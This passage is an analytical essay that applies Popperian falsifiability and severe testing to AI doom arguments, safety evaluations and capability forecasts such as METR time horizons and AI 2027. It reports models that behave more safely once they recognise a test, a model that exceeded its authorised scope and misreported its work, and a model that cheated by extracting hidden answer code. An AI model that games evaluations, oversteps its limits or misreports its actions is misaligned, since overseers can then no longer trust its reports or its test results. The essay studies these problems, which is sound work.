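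Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give a more careful version. They have a stake in the outcome, because they run an AI company, Mechanize, and say that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, but they ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, much as one might ask where to look for element 72. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

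Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence about existing systems in an online appendix. They list cases in which AI models blackmailed people in experiments, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler or encouraged users' delusions, and say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings, and rare. S.K.'s point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, mentions a version of ChatGPT that became preoccupied with spirals, which is harder to call a human failing. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, given what humans have done.

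Nobody seems to have said in advance which behaviour would count as alien and which as human, so these cases are not a severe test of either theory. They do count against the rival theory that it is easy to make AI systems nice, as Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed. But evidence against that theory isn't yet evidence that AI systems will want to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but that this rarely, if ever, happens. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable after all. Norton describes the same tension in the US National Academy of Sciences' case against creationism. In 1999 the Academy said that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested", but in 2008 it answered a challenge from creationists by showing how the complex structures they pointed to could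 have evolved.

The charge of unfalsifiability makes more sense as a complaint about how people defend the theory. Norton thinks a proposal can be unfalsifiable either because no evidence bears on it or because its supporters keep finding ways around the evidence. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of the second, saying that the two failed to foresee today's friendly language models and then claimed their theory had always been compatible with them.

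S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without humans or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. Yudkowsky and Soares place the danger at the point where an AI becomes able to win, so this reply isn't necessarily an excuse invented afterwards. But if systems with hostile aims would behave well until then, both sides expect good behaviour now, and it corroborates neither view.

Barnett and colleagues think such reasoning would make us suspicious of everyone. Someone who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison people, but without specific evidence we don't believe it. Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) offers an opposite comparison, with a fraudulent investment scheme. The scheme's spokesperson tells people to ignore theory and look at the record, in which every investor has received 144 per cent of their money back after two years.

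Each comparison relies on background knowledge. We trust the colleague because we have known many colleagues and hardly any were poisoners, and we distrust the scheme because we know how earlier ones ended. Nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI. The scheme also helps the critics' case, because an auditor could look at its accounts and expose it before it collapsed. Pessimists should be able to say what the equivalent of those accounts is for AI.

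An outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly have decayed within an hour, although no one can say exactly when. Physicists trust this prediction because they have tested the law of decay on many other atoms. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it should appear in the sky before then. A prediction about an outcome is much more convincing when the theory behind it has already passed tests.

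### Irrefutable claims can be true

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. Norton notes that the theory of atoms was unfalsifiable for most of its history, because its supporters said atoms were too small to detect. That was a weakness, but the theory turned out to be right.

Popper thought that irrefutable statements could be meaningful and even true. One of his examples was the claim that some Latin verses, recited in the right way, will make the devil appear. "Some prompt will make this AI system help build a weapon" has the same logical form. A claim's logical form determines how people can test it, but not how seriously they should take it. The claim about the AI system is worth investigating because people have found such prompts for other systems, while nobody has found the verses.

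Critics can also ask confident optimists for falsifiable predictions. An optimist and a pessimist might both expect AI systems to become more capable and stay mostly helpful until they are very powerful, and disagree only about what happens next. No observation before then could decide between them, so the optimist's view is as untestable in the meantime as the pessimist's. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that systematically develop the case against existential risk, although sceptics often appear in the media.

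Cappelen and colleagues put the burden of proof on sceptics by asking them to explain how humanity will survive. That is a fair question for someone who is sure there is no danger, but not for someone who merely finds the arguments for catastrophe unconvincing, since that person hasn't predicted anything.

### Breaking a broad claim into parts

Cappelen and colleagues divide the case for catastrophe into two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if at least one premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

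- Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

This lets the two sides find out where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks the risk is below one in a thousand must on average give each way of surviving a chance of about 82 per cent, assuming the ones before it have failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence, but whether 82 per cent is unreasonable depends on the evidence for each way of surviving.

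The division doesn't yet make the parts testable in time, because people might not learn that their oversight was unreliable until it failed. The next step is to derive a claim about systems that researchers can safely study. The following are examples of what a pessimist might predict, with invented numbers.

| Part of the broad claim | Prediction about systems people can test | Refuting result |
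|---|---|---|
| Systems will keep getting more capable | With ten times the computing power, the next model will solve at least half of a set of unpublished problems | It solves fewer than half |
| Training produces unintended goals | Of 100 models trained to be honest, at least 10 will deceive users in an unfamiliar situation | Fewer than 10 do |
| Overseers will miss sabotage | Reviewers will miss at least 20 of 100 faults that a model has deliberately planted in software | They miss fewer than 20 |
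| Safeguards won't carry over to stronger systems | A safeguard will fail more often on a model's more capable successor | It fails no more often |

The last row can also be used to test an argument on the other side. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas then have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, so developers will be able to notice problems and fix them. This reply is persuasive only if what developers learn from one generation of AI still applies to the next.

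A detailed extinction scenario is much less useful as a test. In the online *Resources for Part II* of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. Showing that a step in the scenario is implausible therefore doesn't refute their main claim, and finding the scenario plausible doesn't corroborate it.

Even the predictions in the table need the auxiliary hypothesis that the systems researchers test resemble later, more powerful ones in the relevant way. A pessimist or an optimist whose prediction fails can give up this hypothesis instead of their theory. Popper's rule against ad hoc rescue allows this only if they also say what new result they expect, and from which system.

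## What does it show when an AI system passes a safety test?

A safety test is an attempt to refute the claim that an AI system is safe in some respect, for instance that it won't deceive its users. If the system passes, the attempt has failed. How strongly this corroborates the claim depends on how likely the system was to fail the test if the claim were false, as in Mayo's definition of severity.

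### How many dangerous systems would pass?

Suppose developers have built 1,000 systems, and 200 of them have a dangerous tendency that nobody has noticed. A laboratory tests them all, and every safe system passes. If the test catches 30 per cent of the dangerous systems, it stops 60 and lets 140 through. A dangerous system then has a 0.7 chance of passing, so a pass multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If the test catches 95 per cent, it lets only 10 through, and a pass multiplies those odds by 1/0.05, or 20.

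| Dangerous systems caught | How far a pass favours safety | Share of passing systems that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 1.4 to 1 | 15% |
| 70% | 3.3 to 1 | 7% |
| 95% | 20 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 100 to 1 | 0.25% |

The ratio measures what the test has contributed, regardless of how many systems were dangerous to begin with. The last column does depend on that number. A company deciding whether to release a system needs both the ratio and the last column, as did the college that had to decide about Isaac.

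Popper's severity formula is less helpful here because it measures how surprising a pass is. When 800 of the 1,000 systems are safe, a pass has a probability of at least 0.8 even if the test is perfect, so S can't exceed 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. By Popper's standard, no test could significantly support the claim that a system is safe if people already expected it to be.

Real tests also fail some safe systems. If 20 per cent of safe systems fail the weaker test, a pass favours safety by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1 to 1. A failure then no longer refutes the claim of safety, and favours danger by only 0.3/0.2, or 1.5 to 1.

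Running the weaker test again may not help. If each run had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a dangerous system, only about 3 per cent of these systems would pass ten runs, and ten passes would favour safety by about 35 to 1. But if the test catches the same systems every time, because the rest misbehave only in situations it leaves out, ten passes favour safety by 1.4 to 1, the same as one pass. Passing a different test once would raise this to about 2.9 to 1 if that test catches half of the dangerous systems the first one misses. Popper had trouble explaining, without relying on induction, why repeating a test adds less each time. When every run misses the same faults, the explanation is that further runs can't expose them.

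The detection rate is hard to find because it can't be worked out from a list of passes. Researchers can train some systems to have the dangerous tendency, mix them in with others and count how many the test catches. This gives a rate for planted faults, but faults that arise by accident may be harder to find, and researchers can't plant faults they haven't thought of.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) similarly argue in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that testers can't anticipate every way AI could cause harm. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet serve as a "certification" of safety.

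### Weak elicitation

A system can pass a test for a dangerous ability because the testers failed to bring the ability out. Suppose a system succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts. Testers who make 10 attempts have only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while a user who makes 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance. The testers would need to try at least as hard as the people they are worried about.

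More attempts aren't always enough. Scholefield and colleagues note that changes in the wording of the instructions can considerably affect how well a system does. If the testers never find the wording that works, all their attempts will miss what the system can do.

The researcher Righetti argues that a model that can't do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a non-expert make a weapon. Failure on a test is evidence of safety only if the testers were good at drawing out the model's abilities. To find out whether a model that passes is dangerous, Righetti suggested randomised trials with non-experts, whose results would also be easier for policymakers to interpret.

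### A biology trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Language models had already done better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and experiment planning, but such tests don't show whether a beginner can get the knowledge out of a model and use it in a lab. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. For this trial, the researchers registered their plan in advance and had the results judged independently.

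Among the participants who could use language models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who couldn't. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and these percentages represent about four people in the first and five in the second.

The group with language models did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, most notably at growing cells, though these differences could have been due to chance. The trial therefore didn't show that the models helped, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the share of people who completed the whole series, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a little over a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That makes the trial about as weak as the test that catches 30 per cent of dangerous systems.

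This calculation does not use the actual completion rates, which were slightly lower in the group with language models. Those rates are stronger evidence against a large benefit than the phrase "no significant difference" suggests. Even so, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to about 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate, which would matter a great deal if the novices were trying to make a weapon.

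The result also covers only the models of mid-2025. Anyone who takes it as reassurance about a 2026 model has to assume that the newer model isn't much more helpful to beginners, which the trial didn't test.

### Describing behaviour and behaving

The biology trial tested what people can do with AI systems. Other tests concern propensities, meaning what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Many work like questionnaires. The testers describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do.

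Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to how an AI agent will behave. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running programs or sending messages. In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent would have to learn about the replacement from an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would mention the chance to copy itself or give it two answers to choose from.

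Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list four ways in which answering a questionnaire differs from acting: the information coming in, the actions available, the interaction with the surroundings, and the processing inside the system. To infer safe behaviour from safe answers, we have to assume that none of these differences matters. They call their evidence against this assumption preliminary and leave the question open. But the burden of providing evidence for it seems to be on people who rely on questionnaires.

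A safety test can measure whether a model recognises good behaviour rather than whether it will behave well. In a widely cited set of questions, the model must imagine that it is a babysitter and choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Almost any model can identify the answer people want. If dangerous models give that answer as often as safe ones do, a pass is no evidence of safety, however many such questions the testers ask.

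### Assuming the fault is there

A test of this kind doesn't measure what it is meant to measure, so it lacks what psychologists call construct validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) draws on Popper and Mayo to propose a procedure intended to detect one version of this problem. For example, an algorithm that is supposed to predict which applicants will do well at law school may be better at predicting their race.

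The procedure starts from the assumption that the algorithm is faulty, meaning that it predicts the forbidden trait at least as well as one of the outcomes it is supposed to predict. The algorithm's scores are adjusted separately for every outcome, and then its errors in predicting the trait are compared with its errors in predicting each outcome. The algorithm passes only if the results would be improbable for a faulty one. Coston sets the limit so that a faulty algorithm has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

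The biology trial followed the usual practice of starting from an assumption of no effect, so having too few participants made a reassuring result more likely. Coston's procedure reverses that assumption, so too little data makes a pass less likely. An algorithm that doesn't pass may be faulty or may only need a larger test. If sound algorithms always passed, a pass would favour soundness by 20 to 1. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, and if only half of them pass, the ratio is 10 to 1.

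Coston tried it on a simple model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of four outcomes for 45.7 per cent of the applicants. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted for 91 per cent, and neither did a version trained to hide race. COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, did not pass for race or for being under 25, though it only narrowly missed the limit for race.

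The result for race at the law school is hard to interpret because 93 per cent of the applicants in the data were white. After Coston's adjustment, a model with no information about race would give every applicant a 93 per cent chance of being white, and its error would be small for the 93 per cent who are. If it also had no information about grades, it could only give everyone an even chance of finishing in the top half of the class. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades for most applicants, although the model had no information about either.

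Other evidence against the simple model doesn't depend on these proportions. If we pick one white and one non-white applicant at random, the model scores the white applicant higher about 89 per cent of the time, whereas the comparable figures for grades and passing the bar exam are between 63 and 76 per cent. The case against the version trained to hide race is much weaker, because its scores are only slightly correlated with race.

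Coston treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an algorithm. A score could predict arrests better than it predicts race and still predict crime poorly, because arrests are a poor measure of crime.

### Systems that recognise a test

Every test relies on the system behaving as it would outside the test. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, can change that behavior.

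In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 17 language models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They gave each model 313 requests that a safe model should refuse, in a form designed to make refusal less likely, both with no hint that this was a test and with a full description of the test. They recorded how often the replies were safe and used another model to check whether the written reasoning mentioned a test. The results for four of the models show how much the effect of describing the test varied.

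| Model | Safe replies without a hint | Safe replies after a description of the test | Reasoning that mentioned a test after the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 80% |

A tester who sent DeepSeek-V3 a hundred of these requests without the description would have seen about 45 unsafe replies. With the description, the tester would have seen practically none, and sending more requests wouldn't have helped.

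These figures overstate the problem for ordinary tests. Telling a model that someone is assessing its safety is much like asking it to be safe, so a model could improve without working anything out for itself. When the models got no hint, none of them mentioned a test in more than 12 per cent of cases.

A more worrying result in the study came when the researchers gave models a record of their five most recent test exchanges and encouraged them to consider whether someone was assessing them. These models were 2.3 times as likely to recognise the test as models without the record, and their safety scores were 19 per cent higher. Records of ordinary conversations didn't have the same effect.

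A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. When DeepSeek-R1 had the record of earlier tests, it mentioned a test in 92 per cent of cases, but only 7 per cent of its replies were safe. A model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so its written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it has recognised one.

Fan and colleagues found that models changed more as they got larger, with little effect below about 32 billion parameters. The tendency can also grow as a single model trains. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, or even for a later version of the same model.

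The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. It describes behaviour that undermines human control as already a major practical challenge to safety testing.

### Can a pass count against a system?

Navaie (2026) writes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that when advanced models can hide unsafe behaviour, passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. But if both passing and failing are evidence of danger, no result could support the claim that a model is safe, and there would be no point in running the test.

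Passing a safety test can make it less likely that an AI system is dangerous, but more likely that it is dangerous in a way the test can't detect. Suppose that of 100 systems, 50 are safe, 30 are openly dangerous and 20 are dangerous but behave well whenever they are tested. The test catches all 30 openly dangerous systems, and the other 70 pass. The 20 whose danger is concealed make up about 29 per cent of the systems that pass, up from 20 per cent of the original group. They are also the only dangerous systems left, so the share that are dangerous in any way falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent.

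A pass would count against safety overall only if dangerous systems passed more often than safe ones. This could happen if safe systems sometimes failed by mistake while dangerous ones deliberately behaved well to pass. Anyone who claims that a particular test works this way should have evidence about both kinds of system.

Having information about a test can also make a system look worse than it is. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. The model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

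The institute warned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, since a system may do things it would otherwise avoid if it believes nothing around it is real. The institute also ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, which helps reveal what the model is capable of but makes the tests less like ordinary use. Still, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. This refutes the claim that it always keeps to its instructions, even if it would behave differently outside the tests.

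### A code for safety research

Navaie, citing Popper and Mayo, wants researchers to treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans and data, report failures as well as successes, match the strength of their claims to the evidence, and have an independent team try to break any major result. They could withhold dangerous details if they recorded what they withheld and why.

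The requirements grow with the stakes. Exploratory work mainly has to label its conjectures as conjectures, while a claim used to justify releasing a system has to meet the whole code. A lottery would pick some of the important claims for independent checking, so that researchers couldn't choose which of their results underwent a hostile test. The lottery is close to Popper's demand for sincere attempts at refutation, but it doesn't depend on anyone being sincere.

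In a pilot study, Navaie looked for signs of such practices in ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations seriously.

With only ten papers, the 95 per cent interval for independent checking runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. Navaie considers this low enough to show that the practice can't be common, but the interval accounts only for chance in the choice of papers. Navaie assessed all ten alone, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. A larger study with two readers is under way.

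Navaie also scored eight influential papers, chosen as illustrations, against the code itself. A second reader scored three of them and gave the same score 83 per cent of the time. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published averages for three of the four groups were between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. These studies show that people can apply the code, but they don't yet show how common the problems are or whether following the code leads to more reliable results.

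The code is meant to let outsiders reconstruct a claim and dispute it. It doesn't certify systems as safe, which Navaie thinks no finite set of tests could do for systems that accept almost any input. That aim is sensible, but the code could also require researchers to estimate what share of faulty systems a test would catch. Researchers who follow it are asked to describe the remaining risk and say what would refute their claim, but there is no separate requirement for this estimate. Without it, readers may be unable to tell a test that catches 30 per cent of faulty systems from one that catches 95 per cent.

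### A failed test that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

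To release the model, OpenAI would have had to claim that it was good enough at keeping within its limits and reporting its work honestly. The tests counted against this claim, and the company gave up the release. It could instead have blamed an auxiliary hypothesis, such as the assumption that the tests were realistic. Popper asked scientists to take refutations seriously, and OpenAI did so at some commercial cost. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports one improvement in the model, which was less likely to stop before finishing a task.

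A test that every model passes may be unable to detect anything. This test failed a model that its own developers had hoped to sell, so its detection rate isn't zero.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them. Without knowing what the evaluations were and what score would have been good enough, outsiders can't judge how severe they were or whether OpenAI chose that score before it saw the results. Even doing as well as the previous version wouldn't have been very reassuring, given how GPT-6 Astra behaved in the AI Security Institute's simulations.

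OpenAI plans to find out why the model got worse and to keep refining it. A later version may well pass, but how much that shows will depend on how the company got there. Suppose OpenAI tries 20 versions that all still have the fault, using a test that catches 95 per cent of faulty systems. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 64 per cent, the same as the chance that the soothsayer gets at least one of her 20 predictions right by luck. Coston warns researchers against changing a model repeatedly until it passes, for much the same reason. A pass would be stronger evidence if OpenAI reported how many versions it tried and gave the final one a new test that played no part in its development.

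## How have predictions about AI stood up to tests so far?

Most of the argument about AI concerns systems that don't exist yet, which safety tests can't examine. But some earlier forecasts about future systems can now be checked. By Popper's standard, a forecast counts as a test only if somebody published it beforehand in a form that could turn out wrong. It is more informative if other people expected something different.

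### The time-horizon trend

The best-known forecast comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

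Here *p* is the probability that the system completes a task, *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, and β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is *h*, the task length at which *p* is one half.

This horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days (95 per cent interval 166 to 240 days). An earlier version of the paper gave 212 days, the figure in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Kwa and colleagues also mentioned the rival possibility that growth had sped up since 2024.

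We can test the 207-day doubling rate by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. METR (2026) listed its horizon as 60 minutes in a table published in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about 1.67 doublings. The trend therefore predicts a horizon of about 3.2 hours (60 × 2^1.67 minutes), but METR measured about 12 hours.

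| Model | Release | Prediction from a 207-day doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours |

These measurements are much less exact than they look. One of the main researchers on the original work complained in a January 2026 note for METR (2026) that many people overstate their precision. The 95 per cent interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and a single model can lie above or below the fitted line. If we start from 106 minutes and use the fastest rate in the original interval, the prediction for Opus 4.6 rises to about 7.5 hours.

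The 12-hour figure is also uncertain. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The 12-hour figure includes this correction, but it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if we leave out the publicly available tasks. Better performance can also shorten the estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and falls to 50 per cent success at a shorter task length.

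Someone could therefore defend the 207-day rate by resolving every uncertainty in its favour. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors for different models are highly correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their horizons together. So it would be odd to assume that METR had greatly underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and greatly overestimated Opus 4.6's. The claim that the old rate would continue looks false, though the claim of exponential growth survived.

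### Was the faster rate any better?

In its January report, METR also calculated the doubling time from models released since 2024 and got 89 days. This rate fits GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 better, but METR used both models to calculate it, so the fit is not a severe test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses a proper check, fitting the trend line to earlier models only and comparing it with later ones.

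Opus 4.6 came out a week after the January report, too soon to distinguish the two growth rates. Starting from Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 89 days predicts a time horizon of 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, while METR's long-run doubling time, then 196.5 days, predicts 6.9 hours. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on such a measurement, which is often a factor of two in each direction.

A better test came in November 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Astra came out 283 days after Opus 4.5. The 89-day doubling rate predicts a horizon of about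 49 hours by then, and the long-run rate predicts about 14.5 hours. A working week is 40 hours, so the faster rate passed a test it could have failed, while the long-run rate failed it.

METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime, so this comparison assumes that the old and new tasks measure the same thing. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher says that forecasts from January 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. The old trend had implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

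Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the 89-day rate includes some of this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their finding doesn't affect the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Astra, whose horizons are both well above 30 minutes.

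### One model with three time horizons

Duhem's problem is that a prediction is never tested without auxiliary hypotheses. METR (2026) faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

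| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet again gives about 5 hours for late June 2026 at the 207-day rate and about 45 hours at the 89-day rate. Which rate the result fits depends on how METR scores the same runs. If cheating counts as failure, the result is barely compatible with the slower rate and incompatible with the faster one. If METR leaves the cheating out, the result is compatible only with the faster rate.

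Counting cheating as failure was METR's standard method, and Popper would have approved of sticking to a rule made in advance. But METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It had warned since May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR relied partly on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other models. That was a sensible way to judge one model, but it means Sol can't also be used to test the trend.

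### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. They treated 2027 as a plausible date for this, not a certain one. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would instead transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

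Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. The scenario predicted a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, 23 months after it was published. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until the spring of 2028.

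The forecasters deserve credit for making predictions precise enough to fail and then reporting the failure. The quantitative path they predicted was wrong, but closer than a forecast of no progress would have been. Their verdict on the qualitative predictions is less reliable, because people who wrote a loosely worded prediction are poor judges of whether it came true.

In a later and harsher critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that the original forecast had AI systems completing, by November 2026, tasks that take people months. METR's latest figure is about a week, so progress has been slower than the scenario predicted, even on the scale it used. For work inside AI companies, he estimates that the length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. By his estimate, the scenario was too high by a factor of more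 than 100.

Much of that gap comes from the auxiliary hypothesis that an hour on a benchmark corresponds to an hour of real work. Naam acknowledges that the scenario's writers had expected a significant difference. Kwa and colleagues had also found one when outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. So the data refute the reading of METR's chart as a measure of ordinary research work, which METR had warned against.

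Naam's evidence about growth is more damaging. He finds that between June and October the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than either the scenario or METR's trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. That is quick progress, but a system with a horizon of a working week should succeed at such tasks much more than half the time. However, researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would complicate the comparison.

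The central idea of *AI 2027* is that AI will speed up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. This agrees with the scenario, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Until somebody can separate the effect of these inputs from that of help from AI models, the report corroborates the idea only weakly.

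Kokotajlo responded to the new evidence by saying the intelligence explosion seemed likely to come in 2027 after all, but this is a new forecast that has not yet been tested.

### Forecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament that included questions about AI. The participants included experts in particular fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their forecasts with what happened. Three of the AI questions were about how well AI would score on well-known tests by mid-2025, and the fourth was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

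| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. The four outcomes aren't independent, because a single surprise about how quickly language models improve would affect all of them. If we treat them as one surprise, the results favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns, which would be valid only if the outcomes were independent, gives about 65 to 1.

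The results don't refute any of these probabilities, but they count heavily against the claim that forecasters with a good record in politics and economics will also forecast AI well.

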